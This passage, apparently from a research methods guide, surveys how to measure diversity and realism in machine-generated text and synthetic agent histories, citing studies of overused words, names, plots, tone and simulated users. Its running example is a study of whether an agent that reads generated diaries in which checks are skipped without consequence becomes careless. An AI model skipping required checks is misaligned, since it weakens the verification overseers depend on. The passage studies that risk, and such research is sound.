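| Responses to unrelated prompts | The responses stay on the subject | Whether they repeat ideas |
| Responses to the same prompt with different ideas | Ideas or wording recur more than the shared prompt explains | Whether people would repeat them as often |
| Human answers to the same prompt | The generator is less varied than those people at that task | Whether people behave this way outside the task |
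| Real records of the kind being imitated | The generated records are less varied than those real ones | Whether those real records are typical |

Researchers can calculate the two weaker baselines without collecting any human text. Pairs of texts that express different ideas are useful for checking whether a similarity threshold is meaningful, but the result depends on how finely researchers divide the ideas. If "time is a river" and "time is a tide" count as different, the baseline rises. The baseline may also reflect a writing style that all the models share, which researchers could detect only by comparison with human text.

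### Human answers to the same prompt

When the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) announced a best-paper award for *Artificial Hivemind*, it suggested that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different answers. That is a guess, since the study collected no human metaphors. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a human group might favour the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot, but dropped the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

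*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) describes a later experiment that also compared creative metaphors by people and models, but used a different set of topics. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors for four tasks, some with help from AI. Three models then did the same tasks while role-playing those participants, based on details such as age, education and first language. The simulated sets were all less varied than the human ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. This is much better evidence of a lack of diversity than a similarity above 0.8, because both groups answered the same prompts and the researchers scored them in the same way.

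Comparing one-word answers avoids the difficulties of embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree or a fruit, using 96 prompts eight times each, and counted exact matches. For 20 of the categories, an older survey of American students recorded the first example that came to mind. In these categories, the most common answer made up on average 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the trees named by models and 31% of those named by students. The models also rarely gave some common runner-up answers. For example, 14% of students named an orange as a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers did. The procedures differed, since the students went on to list as many examples as they could, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

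Comparing models with people can be misleading if the two groups answer differently worded questions. When the prompt asked for a gemstone, 30% of model answers were "diamond", but when a smaller group of models had to name "a precious stone", as in the student survey, the figure was 88%. A human baseline also describes only the people surveyed. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The models' answers were more varied than the students' here, but students from several countries would presumably have varied more.

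Generated text does not always turn out less diverse than human text. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 generated ones on the same topics. The mean distance between essays in meaning was 0.825 for the human set and 0.824 for the generated set, while in style it was 0.348 and 0.089. The near-tie in meaning may come from the shared list of topics. Distances that large suggest that most pairs of essays were on different topics, which would make both sets look equally varied. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a mixed result. People used the most even vocabulary in two sentence-completion tasks, but one setting of Gemini 2.5 used a more even vocabulary in word association, and the human answers were only average in how far they concentrated on a few common words.

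A human baseline can also contain generated text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who use language models, found an average similarity of 0.535 among model-written answers to an open question and 0.347 among human ones. If some of the supposedly human answers come from a model, the baseline becomes more uniform and the generator looks more diverse than it is. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, people who received ideas from an AI wrote more similar metaphors than people who worked alone. Using the AI-assisted group as the baseline would have reduced the measured gap between Claude and people from about 0.15 to 0.10, which gives an idea of the size of this error.

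Finally, generated text can resemble human text and still lack its diversity. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) took stories from a Reddit forum where amateurs respond to writing prompts, and had ten models write stories for the same 44 prompts. To keep the human writers from influencing one another, they chose pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. They used an automatic method, which they had checked against human readers, to decide which of two stories was closer to a third. When the third story was human and the choice was between another human story and a generated one, the human story was closer only 30.8% of the time. When the third story was generated, another story by the same model was closer 80% to 90% of the time for most of the models. The generated stories apparently sit near the middle of the range of human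 stories, so they resemble many human stories but vary less. Checking only that each generated diary looks like some real diary would not reveal this lack of diversity.

### Real records of the kind being imitated

People who write for a study follow shared instructions, which make their texts more alike, and they know that someone will read what they write. If a researcher asks office workers to invent a diary entry about a day at work, many will probably invent an eventful day and may well end with a lesson. Comparing generated entries with theirs would be a fair test of whether the generator does the task as people do, but their entries would be a poor guide to the diaries that people keep for themselves.

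Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using marks that people had made for their own purposes. They used 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents, taken from a website where readers highlight passages in web pages. By default, readers did not see one another's highlights. They then asked 18 models to rank the sentences of each document by importance, and kept the top 20%.

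On a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model had 14 choices. Two readers shared about 4.1 of them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 8.7. Some of this overlap comes from where the sentences stand, because both readers and models tend to favour certain parts of a page. The researchers therefore replaced each choice at random with a sentence of similar position and length, and subtracted the overlap that remained:

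excess agreement = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / number of choices

After this correction, the readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more. Those two models agreed unusually closely. Across all 153 pairs of models, the median excess agreement was 0.093, or 2.3 times the 0.040 for two readers, and pairs of the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. The size of the gap also depends on the procedure, because the researchers used the models' top choices but drew each reader's choices at random from everything that reader had highlighted. Treating the models the same way as the readers halved the gap. The study is about choosing sentences rather than writing text, so it is useful here mainly as an example of a baseline that nobody produced for an experiment.

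It also shows that a model may look extremely repetitive compared with a group of people but almost normal compared with one person. Agreement between two runs of GPT-5.4 was 0.272, nearly seven times the agreement between two readers but only slightly more than the 0.239 between two random selections from one reader's highlights. The 0.239 overstates the reader's consistency, because both selections come from a single reading and can contain the same marks.

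The right baseline for the twenty diaries therefore depends on whom they represent. If they are twenty days in the life of one worker, the researcher should compare them with twenty days from one real worker's diary, and repeat this for several workers. One person tends to repeat the same phrases and complaints, so a comparison with twenty different people would make a realistic history look too uniform. If the diaries represent twenty workers, the baseline should contain twenty people, because a comparison with one person's diary would make a repetitive generator look acceptable.

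Real diaries also differ from one another, and the researcher should measure how much before attributing a difference to the generator. Splitting the real diaries in half at random and comparing the halves shows how much difference to expect from chance. Parikh used this method to check whether models' answers had changed over three months. Answers from the two dates differed by 0.031 bits per category, and random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028, so there was no sign of a real change. If generated and real diaries differ no more than two halves of the real ones do, the comparison gives no evidence of a lack of diversity, though the sample might be too small to show one.

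Suitable records are often private, and the available ones may be unusual. The Enron emails are genuine office records, but they come from a company that was concealing fraud. When a researcher has only a handful of real diaries, it is probably best to use them as the main baseline and add a larger set that people write from the same prompt as the generator. If the generated diaries are more uniform than both sets, the result does not depend on a few untypical workers or on an artificial task. If they match only the prompted diaries, the generator may have learned how people invent a working day but not how they record one.

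## Checking vocabulary, sentence structure, plot and sentiment

A researcher who has found suitable real diaries still has to decide what to count in them. The best guide is earlier comparisons of generated and human writing, which have found recurring differences in vocabulary, sentence structure, plot and tone. Nearly all of these comparisons looked at stories, news articles or answers to questions, so a researcher can use them to decide what to look for in work diaries, but not to predict how large the differences will be.

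### Vocabulary that grows too slowly

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had twelve models, mostly from 2024, answer questions from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with answers written by people. They fitted Heaps' law to the human answers and to each model's answers. The vocabulary growth exponent β was 0.618 for people and between 0.531 and 0.576 for the models.

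The exponents are easier to judge as numbers of words. For a million tokens of text, the fitted curves give

people: V = 12.5 × 1,000,000^0.618 ≈ 64,000

Llama 3.1 70B: V = 26.0 × 1,000,000^0.537 ≈ 43,000

The model's curve starts higher because its K is larger, and the two curves cross at about 8,400 tokens. This figure is rough because the curves describe much larger amounts of text, but it suggests that a few generated diaries could have a richer vocabulary than a person's, while several hundred would have a poorer one.

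Part of the gap may come from the length of the answers. People's answers averaged 79 tokens and Llama's 251, so a million tokens contain about 12,700 human answers but only 4,000 of the model's. More questions bring in more subjects, names and technical terms. For diaries, the researcher should therefore compare equal numbers of entries of similar length. The gap in diversity of meaning was much smaller than the gap in vocabulary. The average embedding distance was 0.971 between human sentences and 0.951 between generated ones.

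### Overused words, names and openings

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) identified the words each model overuses by dividing a word's frequency in 2,000 pieces of the model's creative writing by its frequency in human text. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered" and 85,513 for the name *Elara*. Some phrases also had high ratios, such as 1,192 for a heart hammering against someone's ribs. In some models, sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

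The largest ratios are not necessarily the most serious, because a word that people almost never write can have a very large ratio even if the model uses it only occasionally. The human frequencies for single words also came from a general word list, so a word typical of fiction, such as "shimmered", would have a high ratio in a human novel too. The construction with a ratio of 6.3 may matter more to a reader, because people already use it fairly often.

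Small samples can also make words look overused when they aren't. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared an instruction-tuned Llama model with its base version on about two million tokens each. "Radar" appeared to be overused by 2,590%, which the paper attributes to the sample size. Counting how many texts contain a word, instead of how often it occurs, helps somewhat because a text about radar then counts only once.

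In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small OLMo model for stories. They gave each model five wordings of the request, 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. The table compares the rates of five of those words in the stories with their rates in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.

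| Word | Share of generated stories | Uses per million words, generated | Uses per million words, novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 |

Amateur stories from Reddit had rates close to those of the novels, so the gap is not simply between professionals and everyone else. These were smaller models, but Hamilton and Mimno report that larger ones from the same families write similar stories. Asking for a story without giving any details probably makes the concentration worse, though they saw similar behaviour with more complex requests. A lighthouse is unlikely to appear in an office diary, so a check of diaries would look for whatever recurs instead, such as the late delivery in sixteen of the twenty diaries.

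More detailed instructions don't necessarily remove favourite names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 20 models wrote stories that had to include five given items in a fixed order. On average, a model still gave its favourite name to more than a fifth of its named characters. The paper has no figures for human fiction but compares the names with birth registers. *Leo* made up 16.6% of characters in the French stories but 0.7% of registered births. Parents and novelists choose names for different reasons, so the registers are a weak baseline.

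The paper also tested prompts that forbid a model's 20 most frequent names. Repetition fell, but other names became common, such as *Hemlock* in Gemma's stories, and the share of English characters with a name found in the US register dropped from 52% to 20%. A researcher should therefore count every name in the diaries, because a list of names already known to be overused would miss the replacements.

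Openings were less concentrated than names. The most common four-word opening began about 3% to 4% of the stories in the median model and 22% in the most repetitive one. An opening with a 3% share has about a 12% chance of appearing twice or more in twenty diaries, so it would do little harm there. In a history with 2,000 entries, it would appear about 60 times. Finding such an opening beforehand takes a test batch of several hundred entries.

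Some repeated phrases are conventional in their genre. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that "once upon a time" appears in 59% of TinyStories, an earlier collection of generated stories. In the newer SimpleStories collection, the most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", at 7.5%. Human fairy tales would also use "once upon a time" often, and without a human baseline neither percentage shows overuse. Counts within a single long text need a baseline too. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "despite these challenges" 16 times in one generated book and "I began to" more than fifty times, but a person's memoir might contain the second phrase nearly as often.

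### Sentence structure

Syntactic templates, like the compression ratio for parts of speech, use word classes to detect repeated sentence patterns. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines a template as a sequence of word classes, such as pronoun, verb, article and noun, that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. It looks for sequences of four to eight words.

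The choice of template measure affects how well two collections can be compared. With the 100 most common six-word patterns, every text in TinyStories contained at least one template, as did 88.9% of the texts in SimpleStories. Shares this close to 100% leave little room for comparison. The number of templates per token separated the collections better, at 0.026 for TinyStories and 0.016 for SimpleStories.

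Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, note that the work on templates found more repetition in models than in people. Their own study used a detailed computer grammar of English, which identifies nearly 300 constructions, to compare opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions by six models that received only the headline and the first three words. The entropy of the constructions was 3.342 for the journalists and 3.221 to 3.284 for the models. If these figures use natural logarithms, the effective number of constructions is about 28 for the journalists and 25 to 27 for the models, which is a small difference.

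The result was reversed for lexical types, which are classes of words that behave alike in grammar. Five of the six models had a higher entropy than the journalists. The highest model entropy was 4.877, and the journalists' was 4.727. But the journalists used more dictionary entries than any of the models. In samples of 25,000 sentences, they used between 5,300 and 6,200 entries that were missing from a given model's text, which had only 2,000 to 2,700 of its own.

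Pooling the six models' text reversed this vocabulary gap, since the pool contained more entries that were absent from the journalists' text than vice versa. Pooling did not widen the range of constructions. The pooled entropy was 3.265, lower than that of the best single model, because the models favour the same common constructions. Using several generators to write a set of diaries might therefore vary the vocabulary without making the sentence structure any less uniform.

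The study also compared 12 individual journalists. They differed more from one another than from a model, while the models hardly differed among themselves. Thennal and Hatzel found the same pattern in stories. All six models date from 2023 or earlier. The individual constructions that seemed to separate people from models were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

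A study of style tested newer models with a design that would suit diaries well. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček gave each model the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts from many genres. The model continued each text, and the researchers kept the rest of the original, usually about 1,500 words, for comparison. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), they scored the continuations by 16 models on six dimensions of style.

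Most models shifted towards a more informational style and more explicit references, and away from wording that depends on the situation. In a diary, a similar shift might replace "same trouble with the van again" with a full account of the problem. But the models hardly changed how narrative the texts were, and some stayed very close to the original style overall. The second halves of the human texts differed from the first halves by an average of 1.5 points on the first dimension, so a comparison of diaries should allow for that much natural change. To copy this design, a researcher would give the generator the first half of a real diary and compare its continuation with the real second half.

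### Events that keep coming back

Repeated plots are harder to count than repeated words, because the same event can appear in different wording. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, show this with a short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations of the story was similar to Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman directs the man to the second street on the left, in 18 to the second on the right, and in 16 he mentions a bakery.

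The main experiment used 50 prompts from Reddit and the openings of 50 plot summaries of television episodes. Xu and colleagues cut each resulting story into short segments. At every break they had a model write 20 continuations, and GPT-4 judged whether the event in a later segment also occurred in them. Events from stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 recurred often, while events from human stories rarely did. Events from Llama 3's stories recurred almost as often in GPT-4's continuations as in Llama 3's own, so the two models shared many plot ideas.

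This method is biased in favour of the human stories because it compares them with what a model would write, not with one another. If every person on Reddit had written the same story, and no model had produced it, the human stories would still have looked unique. Thennal and Hatzel provide better evidence on this point because they compared human stories with other human stories.

Xu and colleagues also measured how abruptly a story becomes predictable after a surprising event. They scored each segment by how rarely its event recurred, calculated the percentage drop in score from one segment to the next, and counted only the part of each drop beyond 50%. On this measure, generated stories scored 7.8% to 11.3% and human stories 0.4% to 3.7%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites their study for a gap in plot diversity of "7 to 9 times", but the gap is 7 to 9 percentage points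 and concerns pacing.

The judging step is the most useful part to borrow. On 20 pairs of plot segments, the model's judgments of whether two events matched correlated at 0.85 with those of four readers, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity, 0.33 for self-BLEU and 0.07 for the compression ratio. For twenty diaries with eight events each, checking every event against the 19 other diaries takes 3,040 questions, which a model can answer with little compute. The same check on the real diaries would show how often events normally recur.

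Characters can be formulaic as well. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in stories by humans and by eight models. The models' characters were more stylized, more often symbolic and more likely to change during the story. The paper suggests that the symbolism points to underlying themes and lessons. If so, the lesson that ends each of the twenty diaries may have the same origin, although the study is about fiction and did not count lessons.

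### Tension and predictable endings

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures a story's tension by how hard its ending is to guess. Starting a tenth of the way into the story, one model wrote 100 possible endings after each sentence, and a second model checked which of them matched the real ending. The share of failed guesses is high while the outcome is open. The researchers compared 261 stories from the *New Yorker* and two collections of amateur stories with 320 stories by ten leading models.

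| Stories | Failed guesses, whole story | Failed guesses, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateur, selected | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateur, unselected | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading models | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.4% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 13.7% |

The gap is widest near the end, by which point most of the generated stories have already revealed the outcome. GPT-5.2 is an exception, scoring about as high as the amateurs. Endings became less predictable when the models first wrote a detailed plan based on the structure of a published story, and Sonnet's figure for the last fifth rose from 13.7% to 34.0%. How early a story resolves therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks for it.

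The measure is uncertain for two reasons. Five readers rated the tension of only six stories, and the correlation between their ratings and the share of failed guesses was 0.657. The guesses also came from a model, which may predict other models' stories more easily than human ones. Sui and colleagues used different models for guessing and writing, but this doesn't solve the problem if models share tendencies.

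A story with a predictable ending can still leave parts of its plot unresolved. Xu and colleagues noticed that generated stories often rush to a conclusion and leave suspenseful parts of the plot unexplained, while the human writers explained them. For diaries, it is therefore better to count the loose ends in both sets than to assume that the generated set has fewer.

### Tone

The clearest figures on happy endings come from an old paper, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), which sorted human and GPT-4 stories by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall. Two patterns that usually end badly, a gradual fall and a fall-rise-fall, together made up 23.9% of the human stories but 3.0% of GPT-4's. A steady rise made up 4.4% of the human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's stories followed a single pattern, a fall and then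 a recovery, which was also the most common pattern in the human stories.

*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found a similar bias in science fiction by mapping which characters appear together and whether they get on. Relationships were more positive in the generated stories than in the human ones, and groups of friendly characters were more tightly connected. The networks also varied much less among the generated stories than among the human ones.

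Evidence about the tone of current models is limited. Neither study covers a model from 2026, and developers have changed their training considerably since GPT-4. Sui and colleagues tested newer models, but for predictability, and a predictable story can still end badly. Researchers therefore have to check whether the generator they use avoids unhappy endings.

The check is particularly important in the diary study, where the agent skips checks and nothing goes wrong. If the generator also makes everything turn out well in the neutral diaries, both groups of agents might become careless, and comparing them would show no effect. No experiment cited here has tested whether this happens.

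### An inspection before the study

Before giving any diaries to an agent, a researcher can generate a few hundred entries with the final prompt, divide them at random into two halves, and collect human entries of similar length. The inspection then takes five steps:

1. List the first four words of every entry in the first half, and calculate the share of the most common opening.
2. Read the last sentence of every entry and label what it does, for example give a lesson, make a plan or simply stop.
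3. Count the share of entries that contain each name, place and main event, without relying on a list of known favourites.
4. Tag the word classes and count the most common six-word templates per thousand words.
5. Score the sentiment of each whole entry and of its last fifth, and plot both distributions beside the human ones.

Each step needs the same count for the human entries. Average sentiment alone is not enough, because uniformly mild days can have the same average as a mixture of good and terrible ones. The share of entries that end badly is the first figure to compare. Automatic sentiment scores may also be unreliable for dry office prose, so a person should check a sample.

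Among hundreds of phrases and templates, some will seem overused by chance, so the researcher should note suspicious patterns in the first half of the sample and count only those in the second. With only twenty generated and twenty human diaries, the differences have to be large. If ten of the generated diaries and three of the human ones ended with a lesson, the gap would be just wide enough, since chance alone would produce one at least that wide about 4% of the time.

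## Checking long histories for missing repetition and too much coherence

The five steps above check each entry separately, so a history can pass all of them and still be unlike a real record. Some faults show up only when someone reads the entries in order. In a real office, a printer that jams in March will probably jam again in April without anyone having learned anything from it.

### Two kinds of repetition

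Real records contain dull repetition and unfinished tasks. Someone asks for the same password reset three times, gets the same error message all week, or starts a spreadsheet and never mentions it again. Generated records tend to repeat themes and phrasing instead. Each day brings a new problem, described and solved in much the same way. A history can therefore have too much of one kind of repetition and too little of the other, and a single score, such as a compression ratio, may hide both faults. Suppose a real log of 200 entries contains thirty nearly identical complaints about the printer, while a generated log contains no such complaints but ends every entry with the same lesson. Both logs would compress well, and their compression ratios might be equal.

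Excess repeated phrasing is easy to measure. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* reports lower type-token ratios in generated text than in ordinary human text for word sequences of every length tested. Only an experimental work by Samuel Beckett, in which more than half of the four-word sequences recur, was more repetitive.

Real logs show roughly how uneventful a long history should be. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 2.12 million interactions by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, over three months. Fewer than 10% of the recorded outcomes were positive, such as a like or a purchase, and in most of the rest people simply passed something by. Language models given the task of predicting the same users' behaviour predicted far more activity. The researchers had also removed accidental touches and idle playback,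 a median of 91 records per user, so the original log was messier. It is therefore worth checking what was removed from a published log before using it as a baseline.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a person's interests change from one day to the next:

daily drift = 1 − (topics present on both days) / (topics present on either day)

The average was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the invented people in LoCoMo, an older collection of generated long-term conversations. The invented people mostly kept to the same topics. The size of the gap means little, because a log of video watching and a set of chats differ in many other ways. Its direction fits the idea that generated histories repeat themes too much.

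### Simulated users and real ones

Much of an agent's history consists of conversations with users, who can be played by a model called a user simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer.

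People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error, and had to try again with a user ID. The return took the participant eight turns, while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add bags to a different booking.

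The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A history built from conversations with these simulators would presumably contain too few failed tasks as well as too few short replies.

For each feature, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

agreement = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

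For GPT-4o this gives 6.7 for short turns and 47.6 for politeness. An overall index averages many such scores with measures of task success and of how users rate the agent. GPT-4o scored 71.2 on this index, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style alone, so the missing short turns are hard to detect from the overall index. Even the newer GPT-5.1 scored only 47.3 for style.

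A prompt that asks for untidiness may produce too much or too little of it. In a small test with GPT-5-mini, Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for gradual disclosure, varied tone, uncertainty and frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, signs of emotion became rarer, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

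The human figures have their own bias. The participants were only pretending to have a problem, and real customers might be ruder or give up sooner. GPT-5 also screened out human conversations in which the participant seemed to play the part badly, which may have left less carelessness in the sample.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users who had wanted help with coding or writing. A model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding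 and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. Its coding conversations lacked real users' terse, businesslike messages and added greetings, thanks and farewells.

Part of this gap may come from the assistant, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model. A model also wrote the descriptions, although 15 people who saw three of them at a time picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, probably because the simulated and real users had the same goals.

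Unrealistic simulated users can also affect the agent that learns from them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different user simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that was itself trained on real users' messages won 58%. The study measured the assistants' helpfulness, not their values, so it shows only that the realism of simulated users can affect how helpful the trained assistant is.

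### How planning makes every event matter

Most long synthetic histories come from memory benchmarks, which test whether an agent can answer questions about its past. The builders need to know the right answers, so they plan the history first. They typically invent a persona, list events or changes in that person's life over several months, and have a model write conversations that mention them. The list includes only what somebody thought worth listing, so it leaves out routine repetition, such as a user asking for the same file as last week.

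The plans differ in how much they specify in advance. For *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first decide which kinds of change an agent's memory will undergo and when, then generate the conversations and record what actually happened in them. Their 3,065 histories average about 17 sessions each. In 20,590 of the 50,961 sessions, or 40%, something alters what the agent had stored earlier. The other 60% may still introduce new facts, which the benchmark counts separately.

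Filler conversations are supposed to provide the uneventful part of a long history, but they also cause problems. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *CONVOMEM BENCHMARK*, criticize an earlier benchmark, LongMemEval, for borrowing its filler from other datasets, because an agent might then find the important conversations by their style without remembering anything. ConvoMem therefore generates both the filler and the important conversations with the same process, starting from personas such as IT administrators and financial analysts. This removes the mismatch in style, but any habit of the generator will then appear throughout the history.

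Filler can also be irrelevant without being dull. *UTILMEM*, by Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026), surrounds each user's important sessions with distractors. The prompt requires each distractor to be a full conversation that shares keywords with an important session but has a different subject and purpose. The pipeline also has a model reject any history in which stable facts about the user conflict, such as two different ages. It keeps a question only if the answer gets worse each time the researchers remove more of the important sessions. These rules make the test of memory fair, but they select for histories whose parts fit together.

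The most tightly planned example is a set of French medical examinations, in which a student playing the doctor interviews an actor playing a patient. Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026), in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs*, put the examiner's checklist of about 20 items in a sensible order and had GPT-4o write the interview four items at a time, so the doctor's questions follow the checklist closely. They note that the results lack the hesitations, repetitions, self-corrections and interruptions of real interviews, though they did not count them. To imitate weaker students, they altered some items so that the doctor would get them wrong. The share of failed items rose from 10.6% to 39.7%, but the mistakes stayed orderly and did not lead to further mistakes.

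Planning could distort the diary study by making planned events too prominent. A real worker's diary might give a skipped check half a line, between a broken chair and a call from the bank. A generator that has "skips a check" in its plan will tend to make it the main subject of that day's entry. The agent then reads a concentrated version of the experience and may react to it more strongly than if it had lived through it. None of the benchmarks above tests for this.

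### Adding disorder on purpose

Builders of long histories can also include errors, disagreements and reversals deliberately. For *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to generate workplace group chats from a network of projects, phases and people. Around 5% of messages contain a small factual mistake, an outdated reference or a digression. About a quarter of replies disagree with an earlier point or accept it only conditionally, and about 20% of messages have typos, fragments or self-corrections. In about 5% of eligible project phases, the team reverses an earlier decision. The messages also arrive in bursts.

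The chats scored about as well as a month of the researchers' own group chats on most of six qualities, and much better than chats written from a single prompt. This is encouraging evidence that guided generation can come close to real conversation, but GPT-5 also did the scoring, and a model may favour text like its own. The qualities include coherence and engagingness, which real office chats often lack, so a high score doesn't show that the generated chats are as dull as real ones.

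To stop the model from rephrasing the same point over and over, Yang and colleagues have it list a few distinct sub-issues for each phase and keep a running summary of what the team has decided and what remains open. This is a sensible way to prevent repeated phrasing, but it probably also removes repetition that occurs in real teams, such as a colleague asking about something the team has already agreed.

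### Bursts and recurrence

Events in real life often cluster. A printer fails three days running, somebody fixes it, and it works for a month. The usual measure of such clustering, or burstiness, is the coefficient of variation of the intervals between events:

B = (standard deviation of the intervals) / (mean interval)

Suppose the printer fails on days 3, 4, 5, 33, 34, 35 and 63. The intervals are 1, 1, 28, 1, 1 and 28 days, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 12.7, so B, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1.27. If the printer failed exactly every ten days, B would be 0. If it had the same chance p of failing each day, B would be close to √(1 − p), which is 0.95 when p is 0.1.

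Degli Esposti (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, used this measure to study how meanings recur in 28 literary and scientific texts. The texts were consistently burstier than both the random baseline and shuffled copies of themselves. The study includes no generated text, but shuffling is a useful control for diaries too. If B stays about the same after a researcher shuffles the entries, the printer's failures are no more clustered than expected by chance.

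The measure reveals a weakness in adding mistakes at a fixed rate. If a program gives each message an independent 5% chance of receiving an error, the intervals between errors have a B of about 0.97. The history then has the right number of errors, but they aren't concentrated in bad weeks.

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) compares generated and human text for regular patterns. It joined everything that groups of models had written into shared storage, between 75,000 and 149,000 words per run, and measured how many of the text's returns to earlier meanings were part of a longer sequence repeated in the same order. The share was higher than in human books of similar length, which suggests that generated text comes back to things in too regular an order. Some regularity is normal, however. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (Ou, Wang and colleagues,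 2025) tracked how predictable each successive word is in human-written English and Chinese texts, and found a regular rise and fall in more than 5% of the documents in every collection. Neither study examined work logs, where events recur as well as wording.

### What to count in a long history

The following counts need a real record of the same kind for comparison and a reader who doesn't know which history is real. For long histories, the reader can be a model, preferably not the one that wrote the text, if a person checks a sample of its labels.

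The first count is the share of sessions without consequences. The researcher picks 100 sessions at random, and the reader checks whether anything later refers to or depends on each one. If 30 of the 100 have no consequences, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%, so a small difference from the real record could easily be chance. The sample should exclude sessions from the last few weeks, because their consequences may not have had time to appear.

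To check for recurrence, the reader lists every request, error and complaint with its date and groups those that are essentially the same. The researcher then counts the groups with more than one entry and calculates B for those with at least five or six. A planned history may fail on the count alone, because most of its problems appear only once.

A thread is anything that somebody opens and could close, such as a promise to call back. To measure how many stay unresolved, the researcher takes the threads that opened at least 30 days before the end of the history and calculates the share that were still open 30 days after they began. Without this fixed limit, a short history would seem to have a larger share of unresolved threads than a long one. The share in a generated history could be too low, because a model writing from a plan tends to close its threads, or too high, because a model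 writing without a plan may never return to them.

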